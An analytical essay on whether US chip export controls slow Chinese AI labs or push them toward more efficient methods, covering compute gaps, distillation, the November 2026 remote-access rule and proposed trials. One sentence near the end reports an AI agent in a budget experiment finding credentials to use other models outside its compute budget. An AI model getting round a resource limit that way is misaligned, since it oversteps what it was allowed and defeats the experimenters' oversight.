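Estimates of the compute gap differ even more, partly because some compare countries and others compare companies. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. The gap in compute is larger than this threefold gap in chips because American chips are faster. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory.

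The gap between individual companies can be much wider. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Tenfold is a reasonable rough figure for mid-sized Chinese laboratories, but not for Alibaba or ByteDance, which have far more chips than either MiniMax or Zhipu.

The CSIS count leaves out smuggled chips and foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent through intermediaries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Hindustan Times, attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply of AI compute to remote access and another fifth to smuggling. If these shares are right, the CSIS count misses over two fifths of the total and makes the gap look about 1.8 times its actual size. Smuggling is hard to measure, though Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting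 that $3 billion of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia alone.

### What a six-month lag leaves unexplained

The lag and the compute gap together give a rough measure of how much better than expected Chinese laboratories are doing. Suppose the training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. The leaders' effective compute, which combines the two, then grows fifteenfold a year. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute and the same methods has as much effective compute as the leaders had T years ago, where 15^T = 10. That gives

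T = ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years

or about ten months. If the laboratory is actually only six months behind, its effective compute is lower than the leaders' by a factor of 15^0.5, which is 3.9. Chips alone predict a factor of 10. Something must therefore be making up a factor of 10/3.9, or about 2.6.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. This table shows the unexplained factor for a tenfold compute deficit and fivefold growth in training compute.

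| Lag | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 6 months | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 months | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A value below 1 means the laboratory does worse than expected from its compute. With an eight-month lag and fast algorithmic progress, Chinese laboratories do no better than expected, and their methods might even be slightly inferior. A six-month lag also shows no advantage in methods if the true compute gap between two laboratories is only threefold.

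The factor of 2.6 is probably too large to be explained by Chinese ingenuity under pressure. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a laboratory whose methods are 2.6 times better than its rivals' is more than ten months ahead of them. Few people who follow the field would say any Chinese laboratory is that far ahead, and a lead that large would be hard to keep while publishing so much. Even if algorithms improve sixfold a year, in which case the unexplained factor is 1.8, the lead would be four months.

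### What could make up the difference

Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of compute pushes laboratories to try risky ideas that would save a lot of it, while a company planning an enormous training run prefers proven recipes because a failure would cost it much more. This is a sensible argument that pressure may spur some innovation. But Epoch AI thinks the laboratories with the most compute are more likely to innovate faster, since they developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. That history is only moderately persuasive, as Epoch AI partly concedes, because a company with a lot of compute may have made a discovery that didn't need it.

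Staff numbers do not support the backfire argument either. According to Qian, DeepSeek had only a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025, even though a Chinese company could in theory make up for its missing chips by hiring more researchers. She adds that the shortage of compute leaves researchers in China less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder to attract people who already work in America.

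Copying American methods explains less than one might expect, because the calculation already assumes that both sides have the same methods. A laboratory that copied everything instantly would only draw level, and in practice copying takes time. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing within seven months of its release. Even a laboratory that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three more months for a training run.

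Copying can also save experiments. A laboratory that learns from others which ideas work can put more of its compute into the final run. MiniMax, for example, spent 22.6 percent of its research and development compute on final runs, compared with OpenAI's 9.6 percent. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's total compute and MiniMax's share would have a final run only about four times smaller than OpenAI's. The larger share makes up a factor of 2.4, nearly the whole amount in the example, without any discovery. With Z.ai's share of 12.3 percent, the factor is only 1.3.

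Distillation could be at least as important. Epoch AI guesses, without much confidence, that it narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times." When DeepSeek used R1 to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, they matched models with several times as much pre-training compute on a set of graduate-level science questions. On a set of mathematics problems, they matched models with more than a hundred times as much, so no single test is a reliable measure of the effect. Olmo 3, an open model, used a sixth as many training tokens as its best open rivals of the same size and did better on several tests. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens.

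Distillation takes a modest amount of text. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which would come to 100 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design.

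Distillation has limits, however. R1 solved 79.8 percent of problems from a hard mathematics contest. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9 percent. Developers who want models that reason well in many settings probably still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes compute.

Unmeasured chips could account for some of the remaining gap, but only if the estimate of the compute deficit leaves them out. Epoch AI's tenfold figure is based on spending, which should already include rented computing.

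Benchmark errors could account for more than all of this. DeepSeek says V4-Pro roughly matched the American models current at its release, but CAISI's private tests put it close to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. If DeepSeek is right, most of a tenfold deficit remains unexplained, but if CAISI is right, the unexplained factor is at most 1.6. The private tests deserve more trust despite CAISI's likely bias, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and distilled models may be especially prone to this.

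These factors multiply, so a gain of 2 from distillation and 1.3 from spending less on experiments already comes to 2.6. The size of the lag is therefore no evidence that scarcity made Chinese researchers more inventive. It doesn't rule that out either, because every number in the calculation is uncertain enough to allow for a moderate pressure effect, or for a compute effect hidden by other sources of help.

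### Why published gains help richer rivals

A constrained laboratory could also discover methods faster and stay just as far behind. If it finds a method that doubles the value of its compute and keeps it private, its tenfold deficit becomes fivefold, and in the earlier example its lag falls from ten months to seven. If it publishes the method and its rivals use it in their next models, the deficit returns to tenfold and the lag to ten months.

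If the method works better at larger scale, the laboratory falls further behind its rival. With a gain that grows 1.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, the laboratory's compute becomes twice as valuable and the rival's 2.8 times as valuable. The deficit grows to fourteenfold and the lag to nearly twelve months. This could happen without either side making a mistake, since both have better models than they would without the discovery.

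Ideas pass in both directions between constrained and unconstrained developers, but not equally. Epoch AI points out that leading companies follow published research and can study open models as easily as anyone, and that researchers move from poorer laboratories to richer ones as well as the reverse. Chinese developers publish much more than OpenAI or Anthropic do, so an American company can read about a Chinese discovery, while a Chinese company often has to infer an American one from a finished product. Such inference can be quick. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

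The lag in months can also be misleading when the whole field speeds up. If Chinese discoveries raised everyone's algorithmic progress from threefold to fourfold a year, the lag from a tenfold deficit would fall from 10.2 months to 9.2. The Chinese laboratory would still have a tenth of its rivals' effective compute, but it would take less time to reach their current level because its effective compute would be growing faster.

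### The rule of November 2026

The rule on remote access to chips caused a sudden loss of supply that Chinese laboratories did not choose, so its effects are more informative than most comparisons between companies. But National Law Review calls the rule "long-awaited," so some companies may have stocked up or changed their plans beforehand.

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, three days before it took effect. Operators that already supplied more than the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to VOA, BIS said in guidance on 1 December that the deadline is 17 February 2027 and that it will judge applications case by case. Any loss will therefore come mostly after that date.

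The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing chips among connected sites. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the operator later starts using them to supply a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule extends to a non-Chinese customer who trains models for a Chinese company. The exemption for systems that only recommend products or content does not help developers of language models.

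The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule quickly affected supply. The Business Times cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries, and that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

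As written, the rule restricts large training runs more than experiments. At 25 percent utilisation, the roughly 750 H100s that the threshold allows can perform about 4.8 × 10²³ operations in a month. That is more than Meta's researchers used for all their published experiments on multi-token prediction, one of the most compute-intensive innovations in Barnett's catalogue. A laboratory that can still rent that much compute could test many ideas. But operators may turn Chinese customers away rather than check the limit, and a laboratory that has to do its final training run at home may take the chips for it from its researchers.

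### Who is exposed

Losing access to overseas computing power would affect some Chinese developers much more than others. Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas providers, according to The Business Times, whose source says that capacity within China could not replace what Moonshot would lose. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, thinks that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than do developers who mix Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on training systems.

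Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can probably cope with a chip shortage better than Chinese AI startups can. Hindustan Times reports that all three are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, and that they get first access to the best Chinese ones. They also have profitable businesses, whereas the startups DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai must keep releasing new models to raise money.

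For China as a whole, losing all remote access would remove about a quarter of its compute. With σ at 1 and a weight of two thirds on compute, the break-even pressure is only 1.2, so researchers would make up the loss if they became 21 percent more productive, which isn't unrealistic. A company that relied on rented foreign chips for four fifths of its training would face a break-even pressure of 2.9, which is much harder to believe. These differences between companies could make the rule useful as a formal test once enough time has passed.

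Laboratories short of chips may also lose researchers. A Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times worries that engineers without chips will change jobs or leave the country. The break-even figures assume that the laboratory keeps its staff, so they understate the problem if researchers leave for places with more compute.

### Late models and slower discovery

Several companies have reported or predicted delays. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, its roughly 3-trillion-parameter model, in November 2026 but missed the date. A source told The Business Times that the new rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025, but expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing. That would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027. According to Hindustan Times, Tencent's president,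 Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later.

The claims about Z.ai and Moonshot come from unnamed people, and a company that opposes the rule has some reason to exaggerate its effects. Lau's statement is more credible because he made it to investors, who do not like to hear about delays.

None of this shows that the companies are discovering methods more slowly, because a release date depends heavily on how long the final training run takes. Suppose a laboratory releases a flagship model every six months and the final run takes three of those months. If it loses half the chips for that run, the run takes six months and the releases come nine months apart, even if its researchers find new methods as quickly as before. Each model might even include more new methods, since the researchers have had longer to work on it.

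In August 2025, Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which government officials had encouraged it to use. This earlier delay had no obvious connection to a lack of ideas.

A laboratory can release models on schedule even when its research is suffering. Under pressure to ship, it can move chips from experiments to the final training run. Its models would then arrive on time for a while, and the effect of the missing discoveries would show only in later models.

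Z.ai released another model, GLM-5.4, on the Monday after the rule took effect, but the rule did not prompt it, since Z.ai cannot have designed and trained the model in four days. GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, and by Z.ai's account a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If this is true, it is the kind of efficiency gain that scarcity is supposed to encourage. Earlier shortages might have prompted the work, as might the ordinary wish to make models cheaper to run.

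### The crackdown on distillation

American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time as the government restricted remote computing. Both measures make a good model more expensive to train, so the delays are even harder to interpret. A laboratory that loses access to another model's answers must do more of the training itself, and if it also loses chips, it has less capacity to do so.

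Safeguards against distillation seem to have hindered Z.ai before the rule did. Tom's Hardware links the delay of Z.ai's model to reduced access to accelerators, but the model was due in the same month the rule took effect, and existing suppliers still had 90 days to get licences. One of The Business Times' sources says that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason for the delay. Moonshot has had the same problem. According to a person familiar with the matter, it has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to use.

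The size of the lag does not show which of the two causes is responsible. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September, and suggests the gap could grow to nine. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a rise from six months to nine would mean that the trailing laboratories had lost about half their effective compute. Losing half their training chips could cause this, as could losing a twofold gain from distillation, even if their researchers were no slower at discovery.

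The timing of delays may be more helpful. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that limits on distillation should be felt sooner, because they affect the post-training behind intermediate releases, while limits on remote computing should mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. If so, late updates to existing models would suggest that limits on distillation are the cause, and late flagships, especially after February 2027, would suggest a lack of chips. The test isn't fully reliable, since defences against distillation have reportedly already delayed GLM-5.5, a flagship.

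Chinese-made chips will also complicate later comparisons, because a laboratory that recovers in 2028 may have found better methods or may simply have more chips. Tencent and Alibaba executives expect Chinese laboratories to rely increasingly on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Hindustan Times reports that UBS estimates these chips could make up nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors by 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

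## Tests that could separate the two effects

Export controls take away chips and create pressure to find efficient algorithms at the same time, so researchers cannot tell how much each affected a laboratory's discoveries by watching it more closely. To separate the two effects, they need either an experiment that changes one without the other or a comparison of laboratories that lost very different amounts of compute under the same rule.

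### A two-by-two experiment

An organiser could randomly give research groups either ample or scarce compute for experiments, and set half the groups of each kind an efficiency target, such as a prize for the largest cut in the compute needed to train a model to a given loss. The other groups would try to build the best model they can. Each group's score would be the compute-equivalent gain of the methods it finds. Groups without a target could also score well, because a method that gets a better result from the same training compute counts as a gain.

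This table shows predictions under different assumptions, supposing that groups with ample compute and no target achieve a gain of 1.5 and that groups with scarce compute have a third as much. Research effort follows the earlier formula, with a weight of two thirds on compute and both σ and λ set to 1. Gains multiply, so a group with half the research effort gets the square root of the gain.

| Assumption | Ample, no target | Ample, target | Scarce, no target | Scarce, target |
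|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute matters, pressure does not | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Pressure matters, compute does not | 1.50 | 1.84 | 1.50 | 1.84 |
| Compute matters, pressure makes research 1.5 times as productive | 1.50 | 1.84 | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Compute matters, pressure makes research 2.5 times as productive | 1.50 | 2.76 | 1.22 | 1.63 |

The backfire claim holds only if groups with scarce compute and a target beat groups with ample compute and no target. If compute matters as much as it does in the formula, pressure would have to make research more than 2.1 times as productive for this to happen. A score between 1.22 and 1.50 for the groups with scarce compute and a target would mean that pressure helped but did not make up for the lost compute.

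That comparison assumes that a laboratory with plenty of chips feels no pressure to be efficient. Lin and Heim disagree, arguing that American companies also optimise within fixed budgets. If they are right, the fair comparison is between groups with scarce compute and groups with ample compute that both have a target, and the groups with ample compute do better in every row where compute matters. The backfire claim would then hold only if pressure worked much better on groups that are short of compute, which the experiment can also test.

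A small budget also creates some pressure to economise even without a target, so results from the groups with scarce compute and no target do not isolate the compute effect. One remedy is to add groups that have ample compute and are paid for every chip-hour they leave unused. These groups have a reason to economise but can still run any experiment they think is worth the lost payment.

The organiser should measure every gain at the same larger scale, perhaps with a hundred times the compute of the biggest experiment run by a group with scarce compute, and tune the old and new methods with equal care. If these groups' methods do well in their own tests but badly in this one, scarcity has led them to methods suited to small models. That would support the claim that scarcity redirects research, but count against the claim that it speeds up the discovery of methods leading laboratories can use.

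### Trials with research teams

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure how well labour substitutes for compute. Epoch AI staff have suggested giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much each improves AI software. Neither proposal, as described, varies the incentive to find efficient algorithms, but adding an efficiency target to either could do so.

To measure σ, a trial needs a third, much lower level of compute. With a weight of two thirds on compute, a threefold cut leaves 43 percent of research effort if σ is 0.5 and 52 percent if σ is 2.58, which are hard to tell apart. A ninefold cut leaves 16 percent and 33 percent, respectively. Some groups should also get twice the staff and twice the compute. That doubles research effort whatever σ is, so the change in discoveries gives λ, the penalty for working in parallel.

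A recent benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), gives an idea of the cost. In it, 24 experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, and the average cost was $9,123, mostly for the expert's time. A trial with four kinds of group, eight problems and three experts for each combination would need 96 attempts, which would cost about $880,000. Teams working for months on larger clusters would cost far more, but a company that spends billions on research compute could afford a trial of this size.

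Such a trial could also test whether scarcity makes researchers better at judging an experiment before they run it, as the backfire claim supposes. The organiser could ask every group to predict the result of each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn already do this with AI models on 1,173 experiments, and compare the prediction error with the variation between repeat runs of the same experiment. If groups with scarce compute predict no better than groups with ample compute, ingenuity under pressure is unlikely to explain any success they have.

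Volunteers in a trial face milder pressure than a company that may go bankrupt, and a few months may be too short to reorganise a laboratory around small experiments. A large pressure effect would therefore be strong evidence for the backfire claim, while a small one would be weaker evidence against it.

### Trials with AI agents

AI agents are far cheaper to test than people, and an organiser can restart the same agent on the same problem with a different budget. People can't start afresh because they remember the first attempt. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sensibly recommends that researchers comparing budgets announce the levels in advance, use the same problems at every level, keep the model, tools and data fixed, and hide the budgets from the judges where possible.

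TasteVal's *compute multiplier* suits this purpose well. It is the compute an expert needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute the agent needs. A researcher with a multiplier of 2 reaches the same score as the expert in half the time on the same chip. The compute multiplier differs from the break-even pressure used so far, which multiplies labour as well as compute. After a threefold cut in compute, researchers need a compute multiplier of 3 to progress as fast as before, which corresponds to raising overall research productivity by a factor of only 2.1.

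An agent trial could also isolate the benefit of planning for scarcity. TasteVal records how an agent's score changes over its 40 hours. An organiser could compare the score after 13 hours with the same agent's final score when told at the start that it has only 13 hours. Any improvement comes from planning for a smaller budget. If the 13-hour runs finish as high as the 40-hour runs, planning has made up for the whole loss, which would favour the backfire claim. Planning has made up for none of the loss if the 13-hour runs finish no higher than the 40-hour runs had scored by hour 13.

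The last hours of compute seem to have some value. Jaffe and Sherburn report that 43 percent of runs by Claude Fable 5.1 improved their solution after the first 30 hours, compared with 21 percent for the older GPT-5. The other 57 percent of Fable's runs made no improvement in the last quarter of their time.

They also tested whether more reasoning can replace experiments. When they made Claude Opus 5 keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting for results, its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and total cost rose by 53 percent. The 95 percent interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra reasoning may have had no effect. Extra reasoning also uses chips, which a laboratory under export controls may not have.

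### What studies of agents' budgets have found

Of the recent studies, *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying an agent's compute budget while holding everything else fixed. In it, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra tried to improve a 35-billion-parameter open model on tests of software repair and of working in a computer terminal, first with $500 for training and other services and then with $1,000. Three of the four scores rose with the larger budget, two of them by less than 3 percentage points. Opus 5 spent nearly twice as much on the terminal test with the larger budget, but its score fell by 6 points. Each combination was run only once, so this could easily be chance.

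A bigger problem is that no agent used up its budget. The two agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) likewise left more than half of their API budgets unspent, and one stopped seven hours before its deadline even though its own reviewer had just rejected its paper again. Lowering a limit that agents never reach has no effect, so a careless organiser would wrongly conclude that compute hardly matters. The organiser should first measure how much agents use when given a generous budget, then set the low budget well below that.

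Other studies compare agents by how much compute they chose to use, which is weaker evidence because an agent whose search is going well may continue for longer. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs that used more of their compute budget scored higher, with a correlation of 0.55 across 312 runs even when the agent and model were the same. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and agents used the remaining compute mostly for retries, debugging and similar experiments. *MLS-Bench* (2026) let five agents decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute among experiments on training language models. Only GPT-5.4 improved its result, and it used little of the available compute.

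These results suggest that many agents use extra compute badly. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that the returns to spending on agents fall faster than the returns to spending on people, because agents solve many problems cheaply and then stop making progress. If so, an agent trial will understate how much losing chips hurts a human laboratory. Newer agents may use long budgets better, so the trial would need repeating.

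Researchers can use AI agents instead of people to measure the value of more experiments, at least for modest improvements. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the agents' solutions and found none with a component new to the literature. The human solutions had none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something like latent attention. If agents with a third of the compute find nearly as much, the compute effect is small for this kind of work and the backfire claim becomes more plausible. If they find less than half as much, pressure would have to more than double research productivity to make up for the lost compute.

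Experiments with agents cannot reproduce the commercial pressure on a company. An organiser can redirect an agent's search towards efficiency and see what it finds. But an agent doesn't answer to investors or risk losing a job, so these experiments cannot test whether a chip shortage makes people work harder or makes managers cancel weak projects sooner.

The agent may respond to a tight budget in unwelcome ways, though. Meng and colleagues stopped one run after Opus 5 found credentials that let it use other models without drawing on its budget. An organiser who missed this would overestimate how well the agent copes with scarcity.

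### An event study of the November 2026 rule

Researchers could use the rule on remote access to chips to test the two effects in real companies. In an *event study*, they would compare laboratories that rented most of their compute abroad with laboratories that had chips at home, to see how each group's rate of discovery changes after the rule.

Let r be the logarithm of a laboratory's rate of discovery, measured by the compute-equivalent gain of the methods it publishes in a year. Let s be the share of its research compute that the rule takes away. For laboratory i in year t, researchers could fit

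r_it = a_i + b_t + η ln(1 − s_i) × after_t + ε_it

The term a covers lasting differences between laboratories, b covers anything that affects all of them in a given year, and ε is the remaining error. "After" is 1 once the rule takes effect and 0 before. The number of interest is η, the percentage by which discovery falls when a laboratory loses 1 percent of its compute.

If compute has a weight of two thirds and pressure has no effect, η should be about 0.67. A value between 0 and 0.67 would mean that pressure made up for part of the loss, and 0 would mean that it made up for all of it. A negative η would favour the backfire claim, because the laboratories that lost the most compute would have sped up relative to the others.

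The first difficulty is finding s, because laboratories rarely say how much of their research compute is abroad. The rule will, however, generate records. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from China or other restricted countries. National Law Review adds that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own checks. BIS could let independent researchers use these records in confidence, much as statistical agencies do with company data.

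A laboratory's reliance on foreign chips may also overstate how much compute it would lose, because BIS may license some suppliers to continue supplying it. If the threshold applies separately to unconnected data centres, a laboratory could rent several hundred chips at each of several sites, continue most of its experiments and lose only its largest training runs. The study should therefore measure the compute each laboratory lost, counting research and training separately.

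Papers published soon after the February 2027 licensing deadline will mostly describe experiments run before it. Unless laboratories disclose when they ran their experiments, measurement of the outcome should start no earlier than the second half of 2027. By then, laboratories will have more Chinese chips and less access to American models for distillation, and both changes may affect exposed laboratories differently from the rest.

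The design also misses any pressure that all Chinese laboratories share. A company with no foreign chips may start to economise because it expects another rule, and the term b would absorb that response. An η of 0.67 would therefore show only that exposed laboratories responded no more than the others did. A laboratory that stops publishing to protect its methods will also look as if it has stopped discovering new ones.

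### Why a small loss is hard to detect

If China lost all remote access, it would lose about a quarter of its compute, and research productivity would have to rise 21 percent to offset the loss. Without that rise, algorithmic progress of threefold a year would slow to about 2.5-fold. The normal rate is so uncertain that nobody could detect this slowdown in aggregate figures, let alone tell whether the pressure to use less compute had offset it.

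Comparing laboratories helps only if some of them lost a large share of their compute. Nobody has measured how much a laboratory's rate of discovery varies from year to year for unrelated reasons, but suppose it typically changes by a factor of about 1.6 (a standard deviation of 0.5 in logarithms). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect of a 25 percent loss of compute, researchers would need about 107 laboratories that lost compute and 107 that did not. China has perhaps ten laboratories that matter. If the exposed laboratories had lost four fifths of their compute, about five in each group would be enough.

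An event study is therefore worth doing if several laboratories are found to have lost most of their research compute. If they typically lost only a quarter of it, finding no difference would be equally consistent with a serious slowdown and with a pressure effect large enough to prevent one.

One advantage of experiments is that the organiser can choose how much to cut compute. If a trial with agents were as precise as TasteVal's comparison of more and less thought, which used six problems, it could easily distinguish a compute multiplier of 3 from no change. Detecting a multiplier of 1.33, which would offset the loss of a quarter of the compute, would require about 32 problems. Extra runs on the same problems would help little, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between problems. Running four kinds of group six times on each of the 32 problems would take 768 runs and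 cost about $217,000 at the price of TasteVal's best agent.

### Measuring the gain from past discoveries

Measuring the gain from each method in Barnett's catalogue would cost less than a trial and would still narrow the range of plausible compute effects.

Researchers could build a modern model, remove one method at a time and train each version at several scales. With 36 methods, three scales up to 10²¹ operations and three repeats, the training would cost about $280,000 at two dollars per chip-hour, excluding tuning. They should also add each method to an old model, because removing a method from a modern one can exaggerate its value. Methods for coordinating many chips, such as ZeRO, would need a separate test on a large cluster.

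If most of the efficiency gain came from methods that took little compute to discover, losing chips should do little to slow the search for new methods. That would make it more plausible that export controls backfire, though the claim would still need evidence that scarcity pushes laboratories to find efficient algorithms. If most of the gain came from methods that took a lot of compute to discover, counting those methods would understate how much a laboratory loses when its chips are restricted.

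### Disclosing the cost of failure

The other step is for laboratories to disclose how much compute they use for research, including on failed runs. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) considers yearly efficiency reports fairly feasible, but warns that accurate figures could require companies to train models they would not otherwise use.

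The most useful disclosure for the dispute over export controls would be a laboratory's yearly total of chip-hours used for experiments, along with the share used for methods it later adopted. If finding a successful method typically takes only two or three times the compute published for it, the compute effect is probably small, but if it takes a hundred times as much, the effect is probably large.

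Comparing the share of a laboratory's experiments that succeed before and after a compute shortage would test the pressure effect more directly. Suppose one experiment in 50 leads to a useful method, and the laboratory then loses two thirds of its research compute. If its experiments stay the same size, about one in 17 must succeed to produce as many methods as before. If only one in 25 succeeds, its researchers have become twice as good at choosing experiments but still find a third fewer methods. A higher success rate could also mean that they have retreated to safe ideas with small gains, so the laboratory would also have to report the gain from each method.
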